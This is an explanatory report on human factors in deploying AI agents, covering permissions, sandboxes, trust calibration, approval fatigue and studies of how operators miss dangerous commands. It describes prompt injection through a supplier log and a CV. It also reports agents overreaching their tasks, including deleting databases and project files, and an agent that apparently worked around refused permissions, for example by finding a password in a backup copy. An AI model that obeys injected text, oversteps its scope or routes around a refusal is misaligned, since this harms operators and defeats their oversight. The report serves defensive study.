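# Human factors in security decisions about deploying and running AI agents

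## AI agents, their permissions and the people who run them

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out tasks by calling tools, for example to run commands, read files or send messages. The operator is the person who decides what the agent can reach, when it must stop and ask, and how closely anyone watches it. Operators may be developers at a terminal, security managers who write rules for a whole company, or private users who have connected an agent to an email account. Their decisions depend on what they understand about the agent, how far they trust it and how they feel while using it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined similar problems in cockpits, ships and factories for decades, and much of the vocabulary for describing operators comes from their work.

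### What happens when an agent calls a tool

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines AI agents as systems that use language models together with non-AI components to call and execute external tools. The non-AI components matter because, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains for the company's Claude models, the model never runs anything itself. It emits a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies the details. Ordinary software carries out the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model then either requests another tool or finishes.

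Suppose a shop's nightly import of supplier prices has failed. A developer tells a coding agent to find out why, rerun the import and report the fault to the supplier. The work might take three tool calls:

1. The model requests the log file. The software reads it from disk and returns the text, which shows that the import stopped at a malformed price.
2. The model requests a command that reruns the import without the bad row. The software runs the command and returns its output.
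3. The model requests an outgoing message to the supplier that describes the fault. The software sends it.

A permission is a setting or rule that determines whether an agent may take an action or reach a resource. The software between the model and the computer is the natural place to apply permissions because it can run a tool call, refuse it or show it to the operator first. However, Anthropic runs web searches and some code on its own servers, and these operations have usually finished before the operator's software can refuse them or show them to the operator.

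Reading the log can be risky because it contains text that the supplier wrote, which the model receives alongside the developer's instruction. For example, a product description could tell the reader to attach the settings file, which holds the shop's database password, to any fault report. This is prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in content an agent reads to make it act for someone other than its operator. If the injection works, the third tool call is still the message to the supplier that the developer expected, but with the password attached. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, gives a simpler example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the screening system to approve it for interview.

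Developers can train models to put actual instructions ahead of data that merely looks like an instruction. But Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, points out that such measures are added to a technology that does not inherently distinguish between the two. It suggests viewing the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that an outsider can trick into misusing its authority. On that view, a lot depends on how much authority the operator gives the model.

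### Four security decisions

For the import task, the developer has to decide where the agent runs, what standing access it has, which actions need approval and how someone will supervise the work. A developer who decides one of these can easily assume that the others are settled too.

An agent that runs directly on the developer's laptop could reach much of what the developer can. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, by default OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can write only inside the current workspace and has no network access. Codex could read the log in the workspace, but it would have to ask before contacting the supplier. Anthropic argues that a sandbox has to restrict access to both files and the network. A hijacked agent with unrestricted network access could send out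 private files such as SSH keys, which give access to other machines. If its file access were unrestricted instead, it could break out of the sandbox and regain network access.

Sandboxes also differ in what they restrict. The one built into Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, restricts shell commands, but the agent's file tools and add-on servers still run directly on the host machine. For unattended work that skips approval, Anthropic recommends running the whole process inside a container, a virtual machine or a similar boundary. The agent can still leak anything it can read if that boundary lets traffic out.

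Standing access is the set of folders, passwords, connected accounts and permitted websites that the agent has before it takes any particular action. Under the principle of least privilege, a person or program gets only the access its task requires. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set this out as a principle for secure software. The *least privilege* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, applies it to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users", which describes an agent well. The import needs the log and the right to update prices, but not a password that also opens the customer records.

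OpenAI limits the agent's access in Codex's cloud version by removing stored secrets before the agent starts work. Access is harder to keep narrow when operators cannot revoke it. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, gave them no way to revoke access to a folder once they had granted it. A new session started without the old permissions, but an old session kept them if the user reopened it. Excess access can cause great damage. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, attribute the loss to an over-broad configuration that let the agent write to live systems during a development task.

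Approval settings determine what happens when an agent tries to use its access. The operator can receive a request to allow or deny each action. A standing rule allows or denies a whole class of actions in advance, for example by always allowing commands that only display information. In automated review, a model allows an action, blocks it or refers it to the operator. Under full auto-approve, the agent acts without requesting approval for individual actions.

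In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) described a default that required approval for every file write and shell command, and acknowledged that some developers bypassed the checks altogether. By November, automated review had become the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. In this mode, a second model blocks actions that go beyond the request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or appear to follow hostile content. Anthropic warns that the mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

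Supervision is whatever lets a person notice and correct what the agent does. The developer can watch each step, review the changed files at the end, or consult logs if something goes wrong. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes logs that record the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked network traffic. The company's security team uses them to work out why an agent did something odd, since conventional security logs mostly show only that a process started or a file changed. Codex does not export these logs by default, so a developer who plans to check them later may find none where the security team looks.

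The decisions affect each other. In Codex, many approval requests are requests to leave the sandbox, so where its boundary lies determines how often the agent asks the operator for approval, and for what. If the developer allows the message to the supplier, the sandbox no longer prevents the password from being sent out. If the agent never had access to the settings file, a careless approval does much less harm.

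Wang and colleagues counted the controls in 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. Sixteen let operators limit the agent's access, fifteen asked for approval during the work and fourteen accepted written policies. They found no system that automatically validated actions against the user's original prompt, and took this as evidence that companies do not trust a model alone to judge safety. Claude Code's new starting mode has weakened that argument, though operators can still add rules that force a request for approval. The count is also weak evidence about supervision, because none of its five categories covers what people do with the record afterwards.

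### Trust and reliance

Human-factors researchers distinguish a developer's feeling of trust in an agent from the act of letting it work unchecked, though everyday speech calls both trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed work on trust from several disciplines and arranged its terms in a chain in which beliefs underlie attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. A belief is something the operator takes to be true, for instance that the agent always asks before it sends a message. An attitude is a partly emotional evaluation based on such beliefs.

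Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the operator's expectation that an agent will do what is wanted when something is at stake. Reliance is what the operator does, however much trust they report. Lee and See distinguish the two because time pressure, workload, self-confidence and effort also affect behaviour. If researchers define trust as the act of relying, they count the effects of those other influences as trust.

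In the price import example, the developer thinks the agent gets this kind of job wrong about one time in three. But it is late, the new prices must go live at midnight, and nobody else is available, so the developer turns on full auto-approve and goes to deal with another fault. The developer relies on the agent completely despite having little trust in it. A colleague at a bank might show the opposite pattern, trusting the same agent a great deal but relying on it little because company policy requires a signature for every command.

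Relying fully on an agent the developer doesn't trust can also be reasonable if the agent runs in a disposable virtual machine that holds test data and no passwords, because the isolation limits the damage. The same choice is risky on a laptop with access to the live database.

People can also rely on automated review without ever having decided to trust it. Michael and Roesner set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but the chatbot created an email draft without asking them. A model had apparently inferred consent from their prompt. A user with that setting would believe they were making every decision themselves, when a model was making some of them.

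Emotion is the felt reaction to events, such as alarm at a deleted folder or irritation at the tenth interruption. Lee and See describe trust as ultimately an emotional response and hold that feeling influences analysis more than the reverse. Part of their evidence comes from a gambling task in which healthy players began to avoid the risky choices, and showed a bodily stress response before making them, while they still could not say which choices were risky. Patients with damage to a frontal brain region that links emotion to decisions played much worse, although their reasoning was intact. Gambling is quite different from approving a shell command, but these results make it plausible that an operator's unease is a useful warning, and that an operator who feels nothing has lost it.

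### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

These distinctions grew out of accidents and disappointments with older machines. Parasuraman and Riley defined the field's basic terms in 1997. *Use* means voluntarily turning automation on or off. *Misuse* means relying on automation too much, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* means neglecting or underusing automation that could help. *Abuse* means that designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, and leave the operator whatever the machine does not do.

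Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. With agents, misuse might be a developer approving the supplier message without reading it, and disuse might be a security team banning agents from work they would do safely. A company commits abuse in this sense if it gives each employee several agents and leaves them to approve the agents' requests, without considering whether anyone could judge so many.

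People are more likely to misuse a machine when its current state is easy to miss. In Claude Code, a keyboard shortcut cycles through the permission modes, and a line in the status bar shows which one is active. An operator who overlooks that line may think the agent will still ask for permission.

Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse largely to false alarms, which often arise because designers ignore how rare the dangerous event is. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 10,000 agent actions are harmful, and a checker catches 95% of the harmful ones but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It will raise about 9 or 10 true alarms and about 500 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 54 is real. An operator who learns to dismiss the alarms is responding sensibly to most of them. This is one way operators develop approval fatigue, the decline in care that follows many approval requests.

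The remedy that Lee and See propose is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the automation can actually do. Overtrust exceeds its capability and distrust falls short of it. They add two finer measures:

- *Resolution* is how far trust changes when capability changes. An operator who feels much the same about a weak agent and a strong one has poor resolution.
- *Specificity* is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. The developer might rightly trust the agent to read logs and distrust it with outgoing messages, or trust it less once it has read text from a stranger.

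Calibrated trust is different from caution. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people with a strong general tendency to trust automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while the others detected 18.7%. This is a single, surprising result, but it counts against the idea that suspicious people automatically make better supervisors.

Calibration also depends on what evidence the operator has. Lee and See distinguish *performance* (what the automation has done so far), *process* (how it works) and *purpose* (what its designers built it to do). Most operators of agents know a good deal about performance and much less about process. Prompt injection weakens both performance and purpose as grounds for trust. A hundred correct imports show that the agent can do the job, and its maker may well have designed it to serve the operator, but it could still follow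 an attacker's instructions in the next log it reads.

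## How operators judge what an agent may do

An operator judging an approval request has only a command or a file name, perhaps a line of explanation, and whatever they remember of the task. The fullest account of how people judge these requests is *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and a later survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. The respondents came through professional contacts and online communities, and they described their own beliefs and behaviour. The percentages are therefore a better guide to which considerations matter to operators than to how often operators act on them.

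### What operators can see

Of the 115 survey respondents, 73.0% claimed to understand their agents' behaviour fully, 24.3% partially and 0.9% not at all. However, 62.6% expressed doubt that agents do what they claim to be doing. At least 41 of the 84 respondents who claimed full understanding, or almost half, must therefore be among the 72 who expressed doubt.

The interviews suggest how someone can hold both views. One interviewee understood only the output and other "observable things". Others could follow the changes to their files but were unsure how the tool decides what to do, when it asks for permission or what happens to their data. Almost half of the interviewees said they had only a partial understanding or none, whereas survey respondents were far more confident. People can probably admit such gaps more easily in conversation than by ticking a box.

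People also tend to overrate their own understanding. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) measured comprehension directly and found that people who automatically accepted an agent's changes understood the code less well than people who reviewed each file. Reviewing may have improved understanding, or people who already understood more may have been more willing to review.

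Most operators try to check an agent's work. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.9% reviewed the agent's changes by hand, 67.0% consulted logs or the reasoning trace (the running commentary a model produces as it works), and 39.1% used another tool or agent. But operators mostly learn from these checks what has already happened. One interviewee approved an action, and the result was not what they expected. Another could not tell what an agent's sub-agents (the helpers it starts to work in parallel) were doing or what instructions they had.

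The wording of the request may not help much, because the model can write the explanation for its own action. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of design decisions for the software around a model, notes that a dangerous command can come with a calm explanation and that hidden characters can disguise the command. Joshi wants the software to show its own warning first, in a separate row. This advice comes from building and testing such software, and it is not evidence of how many people would read the extra row. Among the survey respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. Some looked for one detail, such as the named file (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%).

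### What makes an action acceptable

Operators have so little information that they rely on questions they can answer without knowing how the agent works. Salerno and colleagues asked people which requests they would be more or less likely to grant than others, and which they would never grant. The 98.1% for read-only access therefore means that nearly everyone would grant it more readily than other kinds of access, but not that they would always grant it.

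| Answer | Request or circumstance | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to grant | Read-only access | 98.1% |
| More likely to grant | Controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| More likely to grant | Clearly bounded scope | 81.3% |
| More likely to grant | Tool or vendor they trust | 57.0% |
| More likely to grant | Safeguards that constrain risky actions | 55.1% |
| Less likely to grant | Deleting files | 69.2% |
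| Less likely to grant | Request that does not match the task | 67.3% |
| Would never grant | Sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never grant | Email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Would never grant | Root or sudo access (full administrator rights) | 56.1% |
| Would never grant | Deletion | 23.4% |

Whether a request fits the task is often the easiest thing for operators to judge, because they set the task. One interviewee would probably grant requests that made sense for the task and decline those that seemed unrelated, and 63.6% of respondents looked harder at unexpected requests. The shop developer whose price import failed would need little thought to approve a request to read the import log, but would need an explanation for a request to open the customer records.

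Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, found a similar concern among 203 developers. When these developers stepped in, 65% did so because the agent had misunderstood the task or headed the wrong way, 51% because it had changed more than they requested, and only 34% because of a risky or destructive command. Misunderstandings are probably much more common than destructive commands, so this gap may not mean that developers care more about intent than about danger. Asked where agents should stop and check in, 65% chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% chose ambiguous instructions.

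Scope is how much an approval covers. Several interviewees wanted to keep the agent within one file, folder or working directory, but operators can only set limits that the software supports. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, describe a user who wants an agent to add one event to a calendar and has to give it access to the whole calendar. Their prototype ties each permission to a resource and an action, such as reading calendar events for October 2026. When the agent calls a service, the software works out what access the call needs and blocks it unless the user has granted all of that access. Even narrow access can reveal more than the operator expects. For example, an agent that can read only this week's calendar can infer part of next week's from an event marked "weekly".

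Some operators decide whether to share sensitive data before any request appears. One interviewee first considers whether they are comfortable sharing the material, and doesn't use the agent if they are not. Others want to know where their code goes, whether a company will train models on it, or whether the model runs on their employer's own machines. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), which aims to predict such choices, surveyed 205 users and also found that sensitivity mattered.

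Keeping sensitive data away from the agent is a firmer safeguard than resolving to refuse requests for it. Operators can refuse only the requests they notice, and 21% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues often let agents read secrets or other sensitive files without close review. These were different people from the 61.7% who would never share sensitive data, so the two figures don't show that anyone was inconsistent, but they do suggest that people are less strict in practice than in principle.

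Operators also consider whether they could undo an action. One interviewee's agent requested permission to delete the C drive, the main disk of a Windows computer, even though it was working in a confined environment. The interviewee now asks why a deletion is necessary, prefers to do it personally, and relies on backups and Git, which keeps earlier versions of files. Whether files can be recovered may explain why so many respondents hesitate over deletion but fewer than a quarter rule it out. Salerno and colleagues suggest that approval requests show whether and how the operator can reverse an action.

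Restoring a backup can reverse damage to files but not the disclosure of a password. Read-only access is less safe than its popularity suggests, because reading can expose an agent to both secrets and prompt injection.

How closely people watch an agent varies with the setting. Three interviewees paid less attention when the agent ran in a controlled environment, and 30.8% of respondents were more careful at work than on personal projects. Watching a sandboxed agent less closely is sensible if the operator knows what that sandbox does not protect against.

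Watching an agent do well gives an operator good evidence about that agent, and some interviewees became readier to grant access after doing so. Familiarity with an agent's requests is weaker evidence, because an operator who has clicked through many similar messages still knows very little about what the next one will do. Yet one interviewee had seen many similar requests and "stopped caring", and 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful over time.

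Operators who weigh the same considerations can still reach very different decisions. Wu and colleagues had developers rate, from 1 to 5, how independently they let agents work in 11 activities such as testing, documentation and planning. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, and differences between activities for 2.1%. People may still adjust to context, because the remaining 70.3% includes the ways each person varies from one activity to another, along with measurement error. The results suggest that a team that leaves permissions to personal habit cannot expect its members to set the same limits.

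### Four forms of oversight

Answering requests is only part of keeping an agent on course. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and found four forms of oversight:

- *Control in advance* means setting limits and general instructions before giving the agent a task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. For the price import, the developer might limit the agent to the log and the price table.
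- *Joint planning* means settling the approach with the agent before it starts. Developers break the work into pieces they can test separately, and sometimes write the crucial lines themselves. Here the developer would establish that the agent should skip the malformed price and not guess a replacement.
- *Live monitoring* means watching the agent's actions or reasoning as it works and stopping it if necessary.
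- *Later review* means inspecting the result, running tests and asking for corrections. The developer would compare the new prices with the old ones.

These 17 developers rarely monitored their agents live. They mostly gave agents small jobs, some of which took less than a minute, so there was little to watch. Correcting an agent halfway through was also unreliable, and one developer found it better to stop, rewrite the prompt and start again.

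A year later, 69.2% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, and 57% of Wu and colleagues' survey respondents watched the output and intervened. Longer tasks may have made monitoring more worthwhile. The samples also differ, since 12 of the 17 developers worked at one large technology company. Respondents who said they interrupt agents when necessary may not watch them very closely the rest of the time.

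Many people combine several forms of oversight. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 52.3% checked the result at the end, 50.5% set constraints in advance and 40.2% sometimes let the agent run with little active monitoring. Their approach depended partly on the stakes, with 70.1% paying closer attention when the work was important or risky. Dhanorkar and colleagues found a similar difference between kinds of software. A developer working on part of a larger system read and approved every line, while another, building a prototype for a demonstration, was happy to let the agent "run wild". Of the survey respondents, 31.8% also said that an agent's good performance led them to supervise it less closely.

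Deadlines can lead people to skip reading altogether. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and deciding "I'm not going to read anything". They planned to let the agent generate the code, then test it and ship it if it worked. Such a test can catch a broken feature, but it reveals little about which files the agent opened or what it sent elsewhere.

Developers use shortcuts to check an agent's work even without a deadline. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that they treated a good plan as proof that the agent had followed it, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also skimmed summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least about. One had shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more output than anyone can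 read, which seems fair for code. The shortcuts are less reliable for checking security, because an agent's actions may leave no trace in the code. A log of those actions would help. Salerno and colleagues found that 57.9% of their respondents wanted lasting records or audit logs, but only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited what their agents did.

When operators see fewer permission requests, controls set in advance and review afterward matter more. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and automated review now handles many of the decisions in the other sessions.

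### When an agent is allowed to do more than it was asked

A practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another interviewee found that an agent with full permission created extra files and edited the project's README. Both are cases of overreach, in which an agent goes beyond its assigned task, even if its permissions allow the action.

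A permission check can miss this. Suppose the agent may write anywhere in the workspace. Each time it tries to change a file, the software checks the file's location against that rule, so files in neighbouring projects pass just as files in the right one do. Only the prompt names the right project, and the rule doesn't take the prompt into account. The operator therefore never sees a permission request and has no chance to refuse.

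Sharma and Grossman state that access control can keep an agent within its permissions but cannot ensure that it takes the correct action. If asked to find time for a meeting, for example, an agent with permission to edit the calendar might delete existing events to make room.

A narrower permission would have protected the neighbouring projects but not the README, which presumably sat in a folder the agent needed. Joint planning could have helped by specifying what the agent should leave alone, and later review could have revealed the extra changes. Automated review can compare an action with the original request, but requests leave a lot unsaid. If two projects share code, a change to one may require a matching change to the other, and an agent that did only what was requested would leave the second project broken. The operator might call the extra change overreach or good work, depending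 on whether they knew about the shared code.

Permissions should sometimes override what a user wants. Michael and Roesner give the example of a customer service agent, which serves many people with conflicting goals. If each customer's intention determined what the agent could do, a malicious customer could make it act on their behalf. Permissions and intentions therefore need separate checks, even if a private user with one agent would usually want them to match.

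### What "deny" rules out

Another interviewee was debugging with Codex in a mode where it should have asked for permission, and refused several of its requests. The requests eventually stopped, but the agent kept working. The interviewee felt that it had worked around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that it may have found another way to do the job without bypassing any permission. The interviewee was troubled because they couldn't tell whether the new approach stayed within the boundary.

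The problem starts with the word "deny", which can mean several things. Suppose the agent repairing the price import asks to read the settings file that contains the database password, and the developer refuses. The developer might mean that the agent must not open that file, that it must not use the password at all, or that it should leave the live database alone. The agent could then continue in at least three ways:

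- It could test its repair on a copy of the data, which is acceptable on any of these readings.
- It could run an existing script that logs in with the password without displaying it. The agent never opens the file, but it does use the password and reach the database.
- It could find the password in a backup copy of the settings file, which respects the refusal only in the most literal sense.

None of these produces a new request if a standing rule already allows the agent to run scripts or read other files in the folder. They all look the same to the developer, because the requests stop and the work continues.

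Interpreting an operator's decision narrowly is much safer for an approval than for a refusal. Joshi recommends that a lasting approval to run a command outside the sandbox cover only that exact command, character for character, so that any change requires a new request to the operator. A refusal that narrow gives little protection, because the agent can get the same result with a slightly different command.

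The model also needs an explanation of the refusal. Joshi argues that a bare "denied" invites retries and workarounds. A better message would identify who or what refused (such as a person, a rule or a safety check), state that the action did not take place and, for firm rules, forbid workarounds. Without these details, if the program closes and cancels an open request, the model may treat the cancellation as a refusal by someone who never answered. Joshi leaves open whether models follow such messages, which can discourage workarounds but cannot prevent them.

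Some denials do not express anybody's wishes. In the prototype built by Sharma and Grossman, the software blocks whatever the user has not permitted, including things the user would gladly have permitted if they had thought of them. The user chooses in advance how the agent should respond:

- *Ask*: the agent requests the missing permission.
- *Skip*: it suggests a workaround that avoids the blocked resource, or asks how to proceed.
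- *Infer*: a model drafts the missing permission and the user decides whether to grant it.
- *YOLO* (short for "you only live once"): the system grants the missing permission itself and the agent tries again. Sharma and Grossman say this offers no security beyond a log of what happened.

These settings make sense when the user forgot to grant a permission. If the user deliberately refused it, *Skip* could produce the behaviour that alarmed the Codex user, and *YOLO* would override the refusal.

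Salerno and colleagues want tools to let operators choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. An operator could forbid the agent from reading a password file, or from doing anything that depends on the password. Software can enforce the narrower instruction by checking a file's location. To enforce the broader one, a person or a model has to work out whether each new action depends on the password. They often have to do this with the same incomplete information that made the original request hard to judge.

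## What repeated approval requests do to attention

Someone supervising a coding agent may answer dozens of approval requests in a session, most of them for harmless commands. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of practitioners said they had become less careful over time. Research on older security warnings helps explain why. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that measured how often people catch a dangerous command among routine ones.

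### How people stop noticing warnings

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring. It differs from tiredness, because a habituated person can be wide awake and still not take in the warning. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, explain it roughly as follows:

1. The first time a warning appears, the brain forms a model of it.
2. When a similar warning appears, the brain compares it with that model automatically and unconsciously.
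3. If the two match well enough, the person pays less attention to the warning and relies on the remembered version. Further matches make the model more stable.
4. After a break the model fades, so the warning seems newer and some attention returns. Changing the warning's appearance also brings attention back.

This is a problem for approval requests, which tend to look the same each time except for the command. Vance and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers showed people the same dialog box many times in quick succession, then changed its message. Only 14% noticed the change immediately.

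People can begin to habituate to warnings almost at once. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply after the second exposure to a warning. When Vance and colleagues scanned people over a working week, attention partly recovered between days, but not enough to offset the overall decline.

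Vance and colleagues also tested whether habituation changes behavior. For three weeks, 102 students installed Android apps from a store that the researchers had secretly built. The researchers told them to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting photos or charging a credit card, and the students had passed a quiz on these permissions. The permission warning always looked the same for 55 students, while its appearance kept changing for the other 47. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average. Both groups rejected 87% of the risky apps at first, but by the end this had fallen to 55% for students with the unchanging warning and 76% for those with the varied one.

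Students might also have relaxed, reasonably, because nothing bad ever happened. That could explain some of the 11-point fall among students who saw varied warnings. It can't easily explain the 21-point gap between the groups, because both had the same chance to learn this.

People heed some security warnings. *Alice in Warningland*, a field study of more than 25 million browser warnings, found that users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's warnings about a site's secure connection. Users paid much less attention to Android's early permission screens. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues) found that 17% of users paid attention to the permissions when installing an app, and that only 3% of 308 survey respondents could answer three questions about what permissions meant.

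A browser shows a malware warning when it detects signs of a threat, whereas Android showed its permission screen every time a user installed an app, however harmless. This probably accounts for much of the difference, and approval requests from agents are more like the Android screen.

### One dangerous command among routine requests

For its experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated review.

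The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and automated review blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports that automated review alone blocked 800 and the testers alone blocked 6. By subtraction, both blocked 137, and neither blocked the rest.

| | Automated review blocked | Automated review allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
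| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A second reviewer helps most by catching what the first one misses, and the testers rarely did. They blocked about 15% of the commands that automated review also blocked, but only about 5% of those it allowed. If Anthropic had required both to approve, it would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), barely more than with automated review alone.

Detection also fell as sessions went on. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. This is consistent with habituation, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who clicked through requests quickly might have been more likely to reach the fiftieth, and boredom or tiredness may also have contributed.

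Habituation within the session can't be the main problem, because testers did badly from the start. Even if fewer requests had kept detection at 17%, people would still have approved five out of six dangerous commands. Some testers may already have been habituated by their everyday work with agents. Others may not have understood the command, or may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm.

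### Why people reject plans but approve commands

Anthropic reports that users grant 97% of Claude Code's approval requests in ordinary use. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic sees the high rate as a sign that many users click reflexively.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who makes no mistakes will approve 99.9% of requests. The rate doesn't show whether people approved the harmful requests, which is why the experiment needed a planted command. Salerno and colleagues also caution that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

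The figure for plans is more informative. Claude Code can ask users to approve a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, so they evidently don't approve everything the agent shows them.

One likely reason is that operators can judge a plan using what they already know. Suppose the agent repairing the shop's price import proposes to replace the malformed price with last week's. The developer may know that the supplier has just raised its prices, and can reject the plan without reading any code. The same mistake would be much harder to spot in a long shell command. Operators also review a plan before the work begins, when it is easy to change direction, whereas a request to approve a command interrupts work already under way.

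The 39% isn't a detection rate either. A plan contains more to disagree with than a single command does, and people may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they see a danger. The agent could also depart from a good plan later, in a command the operator approves without reading. The contrast suggests that people engage with proposals they can understand and influence, but it doesn't show that reviewing plans would catch more attacks.

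### When a review pays for itself

Reading a request takes time, and whether that time is well spent depends on how likely the reader is to notice a problem. Leaving other benefits aside, a review pays only if:

(chance of harm) × (detection rate) × (loss) > cost of the review

Suppose, for illustration, that one action in 1,000 is harmful, a harmful action costs $2,000, and a review costs $0.25 (15 seconds of someone's time at $60 an hour). Without review, the expected loss is $2 per action, so reviews break even if the operator detects 12.5% of harmful actions. At 13.6%, the average detection rate in Anthropic's experiment, a review prevents about $0.27 of that loss, slightly more than it costs. At the 5% rate found late in sessions, it prevents only $0.10, which is less than it costs.

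An operator who has stopped reading carefully may therefore be right that the next review isn't worth the trouble, but this depends heavily on the assumed values. If the harmful action would destroy a database worth $200,000, a review with a 5% chance of catching it prevents $10 of expected loss. If the loss were still $2,000 but one in 50 requests were harmful, the same review would prevent $2 of expected loss.

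The formula also treats each review as separate. If every harmless request makes the operator a little less likely to notice a later harmful one, it does more harm than taking up 15 seconds of the operator's time. This is a reason to request approval for fewer, riskier actions, even when each request seems worth making on its own.

### When operators turn requests off

Many operators turn off some or all approval requests. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command.

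*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from the issue trackers where users report software faults. Of the 290, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated impact. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to develop their categories, then had an agent label all 290 and checked its output.

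User review was a contributing factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of them the actions were auto-approved, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative. Six reports involved both.

In most of these cases there was no individual request to read, so the problem was not that someone glanced at a bad one and clicked "allow". Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the burden of answering hundreds of requests in a session, which is plausible, but people who report lost files don't always explain why they had turned requests off. One person disabled Cursor's protection against deletion so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

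Paying closer attention wouldn't have helped users much with the uninformative requests. In one example, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, and the approval request displayed a shell script full of error checks and search commands. The request also included an option to stop being asked about that type of edit. Short commands can be just as opaque. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in the file, which the request doesn't show.

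These counts don't measure how dangerous auto-approval is, because people report disasters far more often than uneventful sessions and nobody knows how many sessions produced the 290 reports. Problems with user review were also the least common of the three broad causes that Zhong and colleagues identified. The model's mistakes contributed to 168 reports and failures in the software around it to 218, and many reports had more than one cause.

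### Players who were looking for threats

People catch many more dangerous commands when they know that some are dangerous. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* covers more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions in a browser game where players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. The average player missed about one threat in three, whereas Anthropic's testers missed more than six in seven.

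The game warned players about threats, and about 34% of the commands they saw were threats. Both probably helped players catch them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of visual search experiments, describes studies in which making targets rarer raised the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40% or more. People could still tell targets from other items about as well as before, but they were more reluctant to report a target.

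Rarity is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the game and Anthropic's experiment, since the testers missed 86%. The commands and participants also differed, and many players presumably found the game because they were interested in agent security. Still, the players' results make it less likely that Anthropic's testers failed mainly because such commands are impossible to recognise.

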